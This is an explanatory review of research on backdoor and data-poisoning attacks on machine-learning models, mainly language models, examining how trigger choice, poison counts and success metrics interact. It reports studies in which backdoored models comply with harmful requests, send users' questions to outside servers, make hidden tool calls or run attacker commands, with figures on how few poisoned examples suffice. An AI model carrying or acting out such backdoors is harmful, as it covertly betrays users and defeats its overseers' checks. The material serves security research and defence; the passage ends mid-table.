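# How the choice of trigger affects backdoor attacks on machine-learning models

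## What a trigger is and how attack success is measured

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a machine-learning model. The model then behaves normally on almost every input and passes the usual tests, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it does something the attacker chose in advance. It may classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, write gibberish, or answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a rare word, a whole sentence or even a style of writing. Researchers have studied these attacks on neural networks since 2017. Many different triggers have succeeded in their experiments, but whether almost any trigger works depends a good deal on how one defines success.

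### Training on poisoned data

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values. The training program takes an example, such as a photograph with its correct label, computes how wrong the model's output is (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this across the whole training set. Language models learn from text in the same way. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often words and sometimes parts of words, and the model learns to predict the next token.

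Nothing in this procedure checks whether an example is honest. In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered examples into the training set. The opportunity is real, because developers gather much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out. Some poisoning simply makes a model worse. Poisoning for a backdoor is more selective: each poisoned example contains the trigger and pairs it with the behaviour that the attacker wants, the target behaviour. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that training then minimises as a sum of two parts:

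total loss = loss on the clean examples + loss on the poisoned examples

The clean examples teach the model its normal task, and the poisoned examples teach it the target behaviour. The trigger distinguishes the two sets, so a model can do well on both by detecting the trigger and treating inputs that contain it differently. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) illustrates this with two networks side by side, one that does the normal task and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the normal answer whenever the trigger is present. An attacker who supplies poisoned data cannot add a second network, but training can find parameter values that make a single network do both jobs.

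Adversarial examples and jailbreaks also make a model misbehave, but they don't interfere with its training. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often too faint for a person to notice, that cause an honestly trained model to err. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". A jailbreak is a prompt, such as a role-playing scenario or a strange suffix, that gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) distinguish jailbreaks, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, from backdoors, which are stored in them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards institute, also lists evasion (the class that includes adversarial examples), backdoor poisoning and prompt injection separately. One attack can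 still combine these categories. In what Gao and colleagues call a jailbreak backdoor, poisoned training data teaches the model to stop refusing requests whenever the trigger is present.

Because of this difference, a backdoor attacker can pick the trigger first and then create the weakness it exploits. Someone looking for an adversarial example has to find a weakness the model already has, and most changes to an input will not exploit one.

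### From stickers to sentences

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. They backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier and then a detector of US traffic signs. Each of three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) made the detector classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Later in 2017, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described a weaker and more realistic attacker, who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add examples. The attack needed around 50 poisoned samples to achieve a success rate above 90% against face-recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. One of the triggers was a pair of reading glasses.

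Backdoor attacks on text followed within two years. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a recurrent network, which processes text word by word, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Their trigger was an unremarkable sentence about having watched a 3D film the previous weekend. With 1% of the 10,000 training reviews poisoned, the model classified about 95% of negative reviews containing the sentence as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within 2% of the clean model's. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe other early text attacks that inserted short meaningless strings such as "cf". By the time of their review, which covers 65 papers, triggers also included sentence structure, writing style and choice of synonyms,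 so they define a trigger broadly, as a function that turns an ordinary input into a triggered one. This definition covers both inserting a word and rewriting a whole sentence.

The move to language models also changed what counts as success. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model gives the attacker's label, but free text needs a separate test for the target behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger, and detected it through perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. In other experiments, they trained models to switch from English to German or to comply with harmful requests, and used a second language model to judge compliance. Two papers that both report "95% success" may have counted quite different events.

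### The measurements

The basic measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, obtain it and its counterpart, the false trigger rate, from a single formula applied to two sets of test inputs:

ASR = triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs

false trigger rate = clean inputs that produce the target behaviour ÷ all clean inputs

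Guo and colleagues add that, for classifiers, the triggered test set should leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target class is "positive", a favourable review that the model labels positive is not evidence of a backdoor.

Two further measures concern normal behaviour:

clean accuracy = clean inputs that the model handles correctly ÷ all clean inputs

near-trigger accuracy = inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally ÷ all such inputs

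The term "clean accuracy" has two uses. For a film-review classifier, it counts every mistake on untriggered inputs, whether or not the backdoor caused it. In the language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues, it is the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English, or one minus the false trigger rate. Near-trigger accuracy can reveal unwanted reactions to phrases similar to the trigger, which clean accuracy and the false trigger rate can both miss. Ordinary test inputs may contain no such phrases, so a model that reacts to many of them can still have a false trigger rate of zero.

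ASR should not be used alone. For example, suppose a researcher trains one model with trigger A and another with trigger B, and tests each on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean inputs.

| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour on triggered inputs | 940 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| ASR | 94% | 97% |
| Target behaviour on clean inputs | 30 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |
| False trigger rate | 3% | 45% |
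| Margin (ASR minus false trigger rate) | 91 points | 52 points |

B has the higher ASR, but the model trained with it shows the target behaviour on almost half of the inputs that contain no trigger, and the trigger adds only 52 percentage points to that. A model that produces the target behaviour on every input would have an ASR of 100% and no backdoor in any useful sense. Even A's 3% is enough for somebody to notice, because ordinary inputs usually far outnumber triggered ones in use. Across 100,000 ordinary inputs, the model would show the target behaviour about 3,000 times.

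Measuring rates that low also requires large clean test sets. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which evaluates backdoors in models that use software tools, tested each configuration on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones. A false trigger rate of 0.1% corresponds to five of the general-purpose queries, but it would most likely appear as zero on a test set of 200.

ASR can mislead in another way, because adding the trigger may itself push an input towards the target label. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, checked this by running triggered test sentences through models that had never seen any poison. When the trigger was a writing style such as poetry, song lyrics or Biblical prose, the clean models already "succeeded" on between 79% and 91% of inputs. With inserted words as the trigger, the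 figure was 8% to 9%. They propose subtracting this baseline:

ASR difference = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of a clean model on the same triggered inputs |

On film-review sentences, a classifier built on the language model BERT reached an ASR of 94.7% with the Biblical style and 100% with inserted words. Subtracting the baseline lowers these figures to about 15 and 91 percentage points. Shen and colleagues attribute the high baseline for the Biblical style to two effects of rewriting. Some rewritten sentences no longer resemble anything in the training data, so even a model without a backdoor misclassifies them. In others, the rewriting has changed the meaning, so the attacker's label is now correct.

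This ASR difference compares a poisoned model with a clean one on the same inputs, whereas the margin in the table compares triggered with clean inputs on the same model. If the clean model already gives the target label 80% of the time, the ASR difference cannot exceed 20 points, however well the poisoned model has learned the trigger. A small difference may therefore reflect a weak trigger or just a high rate on the clean model. The problem mostly disappears when the target behaviour is very unlikely to occur by accident, which is one reason Wang and colleagues chose a task in which the backdoored model must write one particular sentence as its summary of a piece of code.

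### Length, meaning and rarity

The properties of a text trigger that matter most are its length, whether its meaning relates to the target behaviour, and how rare it is in clean data. A trigger such as "cf" is short, meaningless and rare, so if an attack using it succeeds, we cannot tell which of these properties helped.

A trigger's length, how common its words are, and how closely its meaning relates to the target behaviour can vary separately. Suppose a model is trained to switch to German when a prompt contains the phrase "reply in German". This trigger is short, uses common words, and suggests the behaviour. "Reply to all of this in German" is more than twice as long, but has the same meaning and equally common words. "Table in August" is also short and uses common words, but has nothing to do with language. "Riposte in Teutonic" is just as short and means roughly the same as the original,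 but uses rare words.

A trigger can be rare because it contains rare words or because its exact sequence of words is rare. The words of "table in August" are common, but that sequence may appear nowhere in the training data. Longer sequences are more likely to be unique, so an experiment on length can unintentionally become an experiment on rarity. Wang and colleagues defined a token's rarity as the share of training samples that contain it (the programming keyword "return" occurs in 77% of theirs). They studied rarity by changing one token in an otherwise fixed trigger. When they studied length, they added tokens that each occur in about 1% of samples, so that the longer triggers did not also contain rarer tokens. Few comparisons of triggers are this careful, and the rest leave it unclear which property caused the result.

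### Four meanings of "works"

Researchers usually judge a trigger by its final attack success rate (ASR), measured after training ends. With enough poisoned examples, many triggers approach 100% ASR, and their scores become too similar to rank them. Saturation here means the range of poison counts in which this happens. Two triggers that look identical in that range may have had very different ASRs with a tenth as many poisoned examples.

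How much poison a trigger needs is therefore a separate question. Researchers express the amount as either a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned) or a poison count (the absolute number). In the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet they had a similar effect on both, while 100 documents were too few. So a comparison of triggers that gives only the rate, without the size of the dataset, leaves out the count, which is the more informative figure. The most useful evidence is a curve of ASR against poison count for each trigger.

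Precision is how reliably the backdoor stays inactive when the trigger is absent. The false trigger rate measures this on ordinary inputs, and near-trigger accuracy measures it on inputs containing something similar to the trigger. A trigger can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a rare word will hardly ever activate the backdoor in normal use, even if several misspellings of it also work.

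A backdoor may fade if developers continue to train the model after it has been poisoned. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the ASR that remains after a change to the model, whether further training or a deliberate defence. A high ASR before the change does not reliably predict persistence. Souly and colleagues took several models whose language-switching backdoors had all reached an ASR of nearly 100% and trained them further on clean data alone. The backdoors decayed at different speeds, and one whose ASR fell faster than another's at first had the higher ASR of the two after 3,000 steps. The runs differed in how the poisoned examples were spread through training, so they do not compare triggers, but they show that any persistence figure should be reported with the amount of further training.

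## The claim that almost any trigger works, and its dependence on the amount of poison

Stickers, reading glasses, a sentence about a 3D film and the string "cf" have all worked as triggers. A testable version of the claim that almost any trigger works is that a model trained on enough consistent poisoned examples reaches an ASR close to the maximum, whichever trigger the attacker chose. The examples are consistent if the target behaviour accompanies the trigger every time the trigger appears in the training data. The number of examples needed can differ from trigger to trigger.

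Let ASR(t, k) be the attack success rate of a model trained on k poisoned examples with trigger t. The claim is then:

for almost every trigger t, there is a count K(t) such that ASR(t, k) is near its ceiling whenever k ≥ K(t)

K(t), the number of poisoned examples that trigger t needs, can vary between triggers. The claim still holds if one trigger needs 10 examples and another needs 1,000, but an attacker who can plant only 50 could use only the first. People who say that "any trigger works" often seem to mean something stronger, that K(t) is roughly equal for every trigger, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

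Even the weaker claim is hard to refute. A trigger that fails with 100 poisoned examples may succeed with 1,000, so one failed attack is weak evidence against the claim. The clearest evidence would be a curve of ASR against poison count that levels off well below 100%. Measuring such a curve takes many training runs, and few researchers have done it for more than one trigger.

### Three triggers on three code models

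Wang and colleagues are an exception. They fine-tuned three existing language models for code (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART), training them further to summarise Java functions in English. Each training set contained 10,000 functions with their summaries, and they kept another 10,000 for testing. In a poisoned example, the function contained the trigger and the attacker's sentence replaced the real summary.

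Wang and colleagues compared three types of trigger. The fixed trigger was one line of dead code (code that never runs), identical in every poisoned example. The grammar trigger was a similar line with a few randomly chosen parts. For the third type, a language model wrote a new comment to suit each function, so almost no two were the same. They tested each trigger on each of three models, at poisoning rates from 0.01% to 10%.

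| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples in 10,000 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | Zero |
| 0.03% to 0.09% | 3 to 9 | Rises from zero to above 80% in eight of the nine combinations |
| 0.1% | 10 | Above 80% in eight combinations, 9.4% in the ninth |
| Above 0.5% | More than 50 | Above 95% in all nine |

In most cases, then, six additional examples were enough to produce a fairly reliable backdoor where there had been none. The exception was PLBART with the model-written comments, which appeared to fail at 0.1% but had caught up with the rest past 0.5%. The claim predicts this pattern for a trigger with a higher K(t). A researcher who had tested only at 0.1% would have wrongly concluded that the trigger didn't work.

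Testing only at a 1% poisoning rate would have hidden the differences between the triggers. Most earlier studies of code models used rates above 1%. Wang and colleagues ranked the triggers using only rates up to 0.1%, because most combinations were saturated above that. In that range, the fixed trigger did best and the model-written comments did worst, and both differences were statistically significant.

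Saturation also hides the effect of other choices. A language model's temperature setting controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. With 5 poisoned examples, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the ASR of the fixed and grammar triggers on CodeT5. With 50 or 500 poisoned examples, ASR stayed above 94% on all the models at every temperature tested.

Where the curve steepens also depends on how the developer trains the model. Wang and colleagues normally updated the parameters after every example (a batch size of 1). With 10 poisoned examples, the average ASR was above 80% at this batch size and below 5% at a batch size of 32. Part of the drop reflects worse training in general, because the number of passes through the data stayed the same and larger batches meant fewer updates. At a batch size of 32, PLBART's summaries of clean code became almost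 useless, but the other two models still summarised it reasonably well.

More training does not always strengthen a backdoor either. With 5 poisoned examples and the fixed trigger, the ASR on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four passes through the data to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the five examples whole and no longer recognised the trigger in unfamiliar code. K(t) therefore depends on the model and training procedure as well as the trigger, so a fair comparison of triggers must keep both the model and the procedure fixed.

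### Count or rate

Poisoning 0.01% of the training data produced no backdoor with 10,000 training examples, one of which was poisoned. The same rate worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with 200,000 training examples, 20 of which were poisoned.

Souly and colleagues studied this effect on a much larger scale in their gibberish experiments. They pretrained models (trained them from scratch on a large body of general text) with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

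An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by at least 50 after the trigger. Poisoning the training data with 100 documents was not enough, but 250 documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning gave much the same picture. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, ASR passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. For another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted a formula to the results:

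ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero, so the power of n approaches 1 and ASR approaches 86%. According to the formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than the weak effect of n.

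Clean data can still matter when the poison count is close to the minimum. Wang and colleagues put 20 poisoned examples into training sets of different sizes. With up to 300,000 examples, the fixed trigger kept an ASR above 70% on CodeT5 and above 60% on CodeT5+, while PLBART showed no backdoor at all. They then used the full set of 454,451 examples:

| 20 poisoned examples in 454,451 | CodeT5 | CodeT5+ |
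|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 2.16% | 2.94% |
| Grammar trigger | 14.1% | 0.16% |
| Model-written comments | 0% | 0.02% |

The abstract describes this as successfully implanting backdoors. The best of the six results, an ASR of 14.1%, shows that the model learned something, because a clean model would almost never write the attacker's sentence, but the other five are below 3%. The ranking of the triggers also became unstable, with the grammar trigger far ahead of the fixed one on CodeT5 but behind it on CodeT5+. A single comparison this close to the minimum is weak evidence of which trigger is better.

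*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents call software tools without the user's knowledge, varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. It covers 161 training runs on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and counts a backdoor as installed if its ASR is at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when those examples made up nearly half of the training data. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the boundary, runs with identical settings succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The clean data kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. So a developer cannot remove a backdoor by diluting the poison with clean examples, and an attacker who supplies too little clean data risks a model that misbehaves even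 without the trigger.

None of this shows that the count is the same for different triggers. Souly and colleagues used a single tag, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, in the gibberish experiments, and three Latin-sounding words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", for language switching and harmful requests. In their appendices they vary the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), the order of the data and the stage of training at which the poison arrives, but they never compare two triggers for the same behaviour. The number in the paper's title is near-constant across model and dataset sizes, which doesn't establish that 250 documents would work for any trigger.

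### How many examples are enough

Other studies have found similarly steep rises in the backdoor's success rate, but at very different amounts of poison. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the backdoor is in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train and share separately from the main model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the backdoor worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 2.7%, half the time at 3.5% and almost always at 4.2% (23 examples). On a model with 7 billion parameters, 15 examples or fewer were enough.

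Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, trained Qwen3-8B to send the user's question to an outside server when a trigger was present. The behaviour appeared abruptly at 40 to 45 poisoned examples. Training the model to do this on every input, without a trigger, took about 3,000. Lai and colleagues suggest that the unconditional version has to overcome the model's strong tendency to answer directly on every prompt, while the triggered version has to do so only on the small fraction of prompts that contain the trigger. If they are right, any trigger greatly reduces the number of poisoned examples the attack needs.

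| Experiment | Poisoned examples around the transition |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: fixed sentence as a code summary, batch size 1 | 3 to 9 |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*: 1.5-billion-parameter model | About 15 to 23 |
| Lai and colleagues: sending questions to an outside server | 40 to 45 |
| Souly and colleagues: switching to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish, pretraining from scratch | Between 100 and 250 |
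| *SilentCall*: hidden tool calls | 750 to about 1,000 |

These studies define success differently, so the table supports only order-of-magnitude comparisons. The number of poisoned examples that sufficed ranges from fewer than ten to around a thousand. The triggers differ from row to row, but so do the models, target behaviours and training methods, and any of these could explain the range. The learning rate alone can have a large effect. When Souly and colleagues reduced it by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90.

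### Changing only the trigger

The most direct test of the claim changes only the trigger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this with three English words in *The Model Plants the Trigger*. Their trigger appears in the model's own earlier reply instead of the user's message. If the model has used the word "dormant" in one reply, it complies with a harmful request in the next. They repeated the experiment with "innate" and "recessive" on four models, with 50, 100 or 200 poisoned conversations in a training set of 1,000. Each cell below gives the ASR for these three counts, in that order.

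| Model | "dormant" | "innate" | "recessive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 94%, 95%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 91%, 97%, 99% |
| Mistral | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 99%, 88% |
| Gemma | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 77%, 96% | 73%, 93%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84%, 96%, 88% | 100%, 98%, 100% | 95%, 89%, 98% |

Averaged over the twelve settings, the words score 96%, 98% and 93%. Each has at least one weak result: 84% for "dormant" on DeepSeek-R1, and 77% for "innate" and 73% for "recessive" on Gemma. No word does worst in every setting. On Gemma, "innate" drops from 100% to 77% when the poison doubles and then recovers to 96%, which looks more like noise than a property of the word. The samples are also small, because ASR here counts only conversations in which the model produced the trigger word, which leaves only a few dozen for some cells.

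Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack is not tied to a specific word. The data support this for single, fairly uncommon English adjectives like the three tested. Even the lowest count, 50 poisoned conversations, was enough to bring most combinations close to the maximum success rate. Testing with 5 or 10 poisoned conversations, or with a less similar set of triggers, might have revealed differences between triggers.

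Lai and colleagues compared a more varied set of triggers by training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of nine phrases, all common in the question sets that developers use for later training but rare in general text. The best phrases, which resemble formal instructions or the layout of an exam question, produced the target behaviour on 94% to 95% of triggered inputs, with false trigger rates from 0% to 18%. Fragments of medical notes such as "mmHg, pulse" did much worse. Their false trigger rates were 28% to 29%, almost as high as the 32% measured in a model whose poisoned examples had no trigger. The medical phrases barely worked as triggers because the models often showed the target behaviour without them.

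### Where the backdoor did not take hold

Results are less uniform in the largest collection of backdoored language models, a benchmark of about 800 that Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built in *ToxScreen* to test methods of finding triggers. They fine-tuned six models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a strongly negative tone, or writing negatively about one particular person.

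There were five kinds of trigger: the word "pls", a phrase stating the year, various names for Joe Biden (a semantic trigger), the prompt rewritten in Gen-Z slang (a style trigger), and, for attacks on a particular person, discussion of that person. Most of the models had a poisoning rate of 10%.

The main results give the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model. The figures in brackets are the rates for the same behaviour without the trigger.

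| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
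| Negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Model size does not explain the pattern. Llama 8B was the easiest model to backdoor for harmful requests and by far the hardest for safety labels. Negative tone worked well on four models and failed almost completely on the other two. Some results are also weaker than their ASR suggests. On Qwen 4B, for example, the trigger raised compliance with harmful requests by only 9 percentage points.

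Each cell in this table shows only the best result, so the table is not good evidence that the trigger matters little and the target behaviour matters a lot. A high number means only that at least one trigger worked, and negative writing about one person was tested with only one kind of trigger. A low number is more informative, because it means that none of the triggers tried for that combination did well.

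Hughes and colleagues report separate figures for each trigger in only a few cases. For harmful requests on Llama 8B and Gemma 12B, the single word "pls" and the names for Biden both had an ASR of 72% to 82%, which fits the claim. A side experiment fits it less well, because the better trigger depended on the behaviour the model was learning. The researchers trained on 1,000 examples at a poisoning rate of 10% and added a penalty to the training loss for any change in the model's behaviour on clean inputs. For negative tone, both triggers had an ASR of 79% to 93% on the two smallest models, but on OLMo 7B the names reached 67% and "pls" only 4%. For harmful requests, "pls" did better, with an ASR of up to 28%, compared with 1% to 5% for the names.

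The table gives OLMo 7B an ASR of 5% for negative tone, but the same model reached 67% in the side experiment with a different training procedure, so the low figure is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the model. In training sets of this size, a poisoning rate of 10% means about a hundred poisoned examples, which would have been ample for the backdoors of Wang and colleagues but far too few for those in *SilentCall*. Without curves for each trigger, we cannot tell whether the failed combinations needed more poison, different training settings or a different trigger. These failures do show that a high poisoning rate is not enough to make every trigger work.

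*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the claim. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the models' pretraining data. Later training on clean data turned the models into agents that could run commands on a computer. One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

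| Model size (parameters) | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Since 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of this training data, a rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Even at that rate, the rare string performed far below the maximum.

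The comparison between the two triggers is seriously flawed because Hu and colleagues tested them on different prompts. The file path was part of the user's request, whereas the rare string sat in a block of extra text attached to an unrelated task. Running the attacker's command may be a more natural response to a request that contains the file path. The figures also come from the end of training, so they combine how well the model learned the backdoor with how much of it survived. Most of the later stages seem to have done little damage, since the rare string's ASR on the largest model was 13.1% after the first stage of clean training and 10.5% after the last. But Hu and colleagues could not measure the backdoor's strength before clean training, because the pretrained model could not yet act as an agent. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the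 rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the only model they trained with that many.

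## Rare, common and unseen words as triggers

Researchers often choose strings such as "cf" as triggers because they assume a model learns a rare trigger more easily than a common one. But rarity is not enough, since the string of punctuation marks that Hu and colleagues tested was extremely rare and still performed badly. Rarity does help an attacker, but how much depends on whether success is measured by final ASR, the amount of poison needed, precision or persistence.

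A word's frequency here is the share of clean training examples that contain it, so an unseen word has a frequency of zero.

### Rare in the data or strange to a reader

A rare trigger need not look odd. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models* (Sun, 2020) compared two sets of triggers on sentences from film reviews. One set consisted of five meaningless strings, including "cf" and "bb". The other contained "wow!", "oh my god!" and "kidding me!", which are everyday expressions but were rare in the training sentences. Both sets reached an ASR of 100% on BERT, with a clean accuracy of about 92%. Sun gives no poisoning rate, so it may have been far higher than either set needed, but the result shows that a trigger can work without looking strange.

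How common a phrase is also depends on the dataset. The phrases that Lai and colleagues tested were common in question sets but rare in general text. The researchers estimated the frequency in general text from substitutes such as Wikipedia and large collections of web pages, because the developers of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the study used, have not published their pretraining data.

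The software that splits text into tokens can also change a word's effective frequency. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) points out that many text classifiers replace every rare word with a single "unknown" token. A misspelling that appears once in the training data then looks the same to the model as every other unknown word, so its effective frequency is that of all unknown words combined. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) found that models can learn the unknown token as a trigger. BERT and later language models mostly avoid this by splitting an unfamiliar word into smaller, familiar pieces.

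### A counting model

*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020) gives the usual argument for rare triggers. It considers an attacker who wants a system to translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". If the training data already contains many correct translations of the phrase, the model has to learn from conflicting examples, which the paper calls a translation collision. The attacker then needs enough poison to outweigh the correct translations. A rare phrase has few correct translations in the data, so the attacker needs less poison.

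Simple counting makes the argument more precise. Suppose that c clean examples contain a word, and that a share q of them already have the attacker's target label. The attacker adds p poisoned examples that contain the word and have the target label. Then:

share of the word's examples with the target label = (p + q × c) ÷ (p + c)

To raise this share to a chosen level s, the attacker needs:

p = c × (s − q) ÷ (1 − s)

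If half of the clean examples containing the word have the target label and the attacker wants 90% of all examples containing it to have that label, then p = 4c. For a word that occurs in 200 clean examples, the attacker needs 800 poisoned ones, which gives 900 of the resulting 1,000 examples the target label, while a word that occurs in 10 clean examples requires only 40 poisoned ones.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how often the trigger word already appears with the target label. Suppose the target label is "positive" and the trigger is a gloomy word, with only a fifth of its 200 clean examples labeled positive. The attacker then needs 1,400 poisoned examples, compared with 200 for an equally common cheerful word whose clean examples are four-fifths positive.

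This model is crude. It predicts that an unseen word needs no poisoned examples, whereas real backdoors need at least a few. It also treats the trigger word as the only evidence about the label, although a classifier uses the rest of the text as well.

### What BFClass measured

Li and colleagues measured how much poison words of different frequencies actually need. They trained BERT to classify film reviews from the IMDb website as positive or negative, inserted a single trigger word at a random position in each poisoned review, and looked for the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR above 90%. This rate rose almost linearly with the word's frequency. They drew a line along the lower edge of the results:

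minimum poisoning rate ≥ 0.092 × frequency + 0.15

The poisoning rate and the frequency are both in percent, so the constant 0.15 means 0.15% of the training set, or about 64 of the 42,500 training reviews. The table compares this formula with the counting model, assuming that half of the clean reviews containing the word are positive.

| Clean reviews containing the word | Frequency | Poisoned reviews, counting model | Poisoned reviews, *BFClass* formula |
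|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 40 | 65 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 800 | 82 |
| 2,125 | 5% | 8,500 | 259 |
| 21,250 | 50% | 85,000 | 2,019 |

The counting model correctly predicts a straight line but gets its slope badly wrong. It predicts that an attack needs four poisoned reviews per clean one, while the measured slope is about one per eleven. This is most likely because clean reviews contain better evidence for their labels than the trigger word. A favourable review that mentions the director also contains plenty of praise, so the trained model can account for its label without using the word "director". A poisoned review has negative text and a positive label, so only the trigger can account for the label.

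Below a frequency of about 1.6%, the formula's constant accounts for most of the poisoned reviews needed. By the formula, a word found in one review in a thousand needs 68 poisoned reviews, compared with 64 for a word the model has never seen. An attacker therefore gains very little by replacing a rare word with an unseen one, but a lot by avoiding very common words such as "the", for which the formula gives 3,679.

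These figures are lower limits, and some words need more. For "director", the formula gives 282 reviews, or 0.66% of the training set, but in practice the backdoor needed about 1%. We also cannot tell from a single dataset whether the constant is a rate or a count. On a smaller set of 8,170 film-review sentences, the same constant corresponds to only 12 examples. Li and colleagues used the formula there to set a threshold for detecting triggers, which does not test whether 12 examples are enough to create a backdoor.

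A common word can form part of a rare trigger if its position is fixed. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Li and colleagues achieved an attack success rate of 99.6% when they always inserted "director" at the same position, such as the start of the review, and 22.9% when they inserted it at random positions. Many reviews contain "director", but very few begin with it, so fixing the position greatly reduces the number of clean examples that conflict with the poisoned ones.

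### Stronger models depend less on frequency

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on a small convolutional network and on XLNet, a language model similar to BERT. The slope was smaller for larger models, so an attacker who uses a common word as the trigger needs less extra poisoned data.

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar difference between four adjectives with similar meanings. Their trigger was a sentence praising a male actor, meant to make the model classify the review as negative. They changed only the adjective and kept the poisoning rate at 5%. Two of their classifiers used Doc2Vec, an older method that turns each document into a list of numbers, which a simple statistical model then classifies.

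| Adjective | Occurrences in IMDb | Doc2Vec with logistic regression | Doc2Vec with naive Bayes | BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
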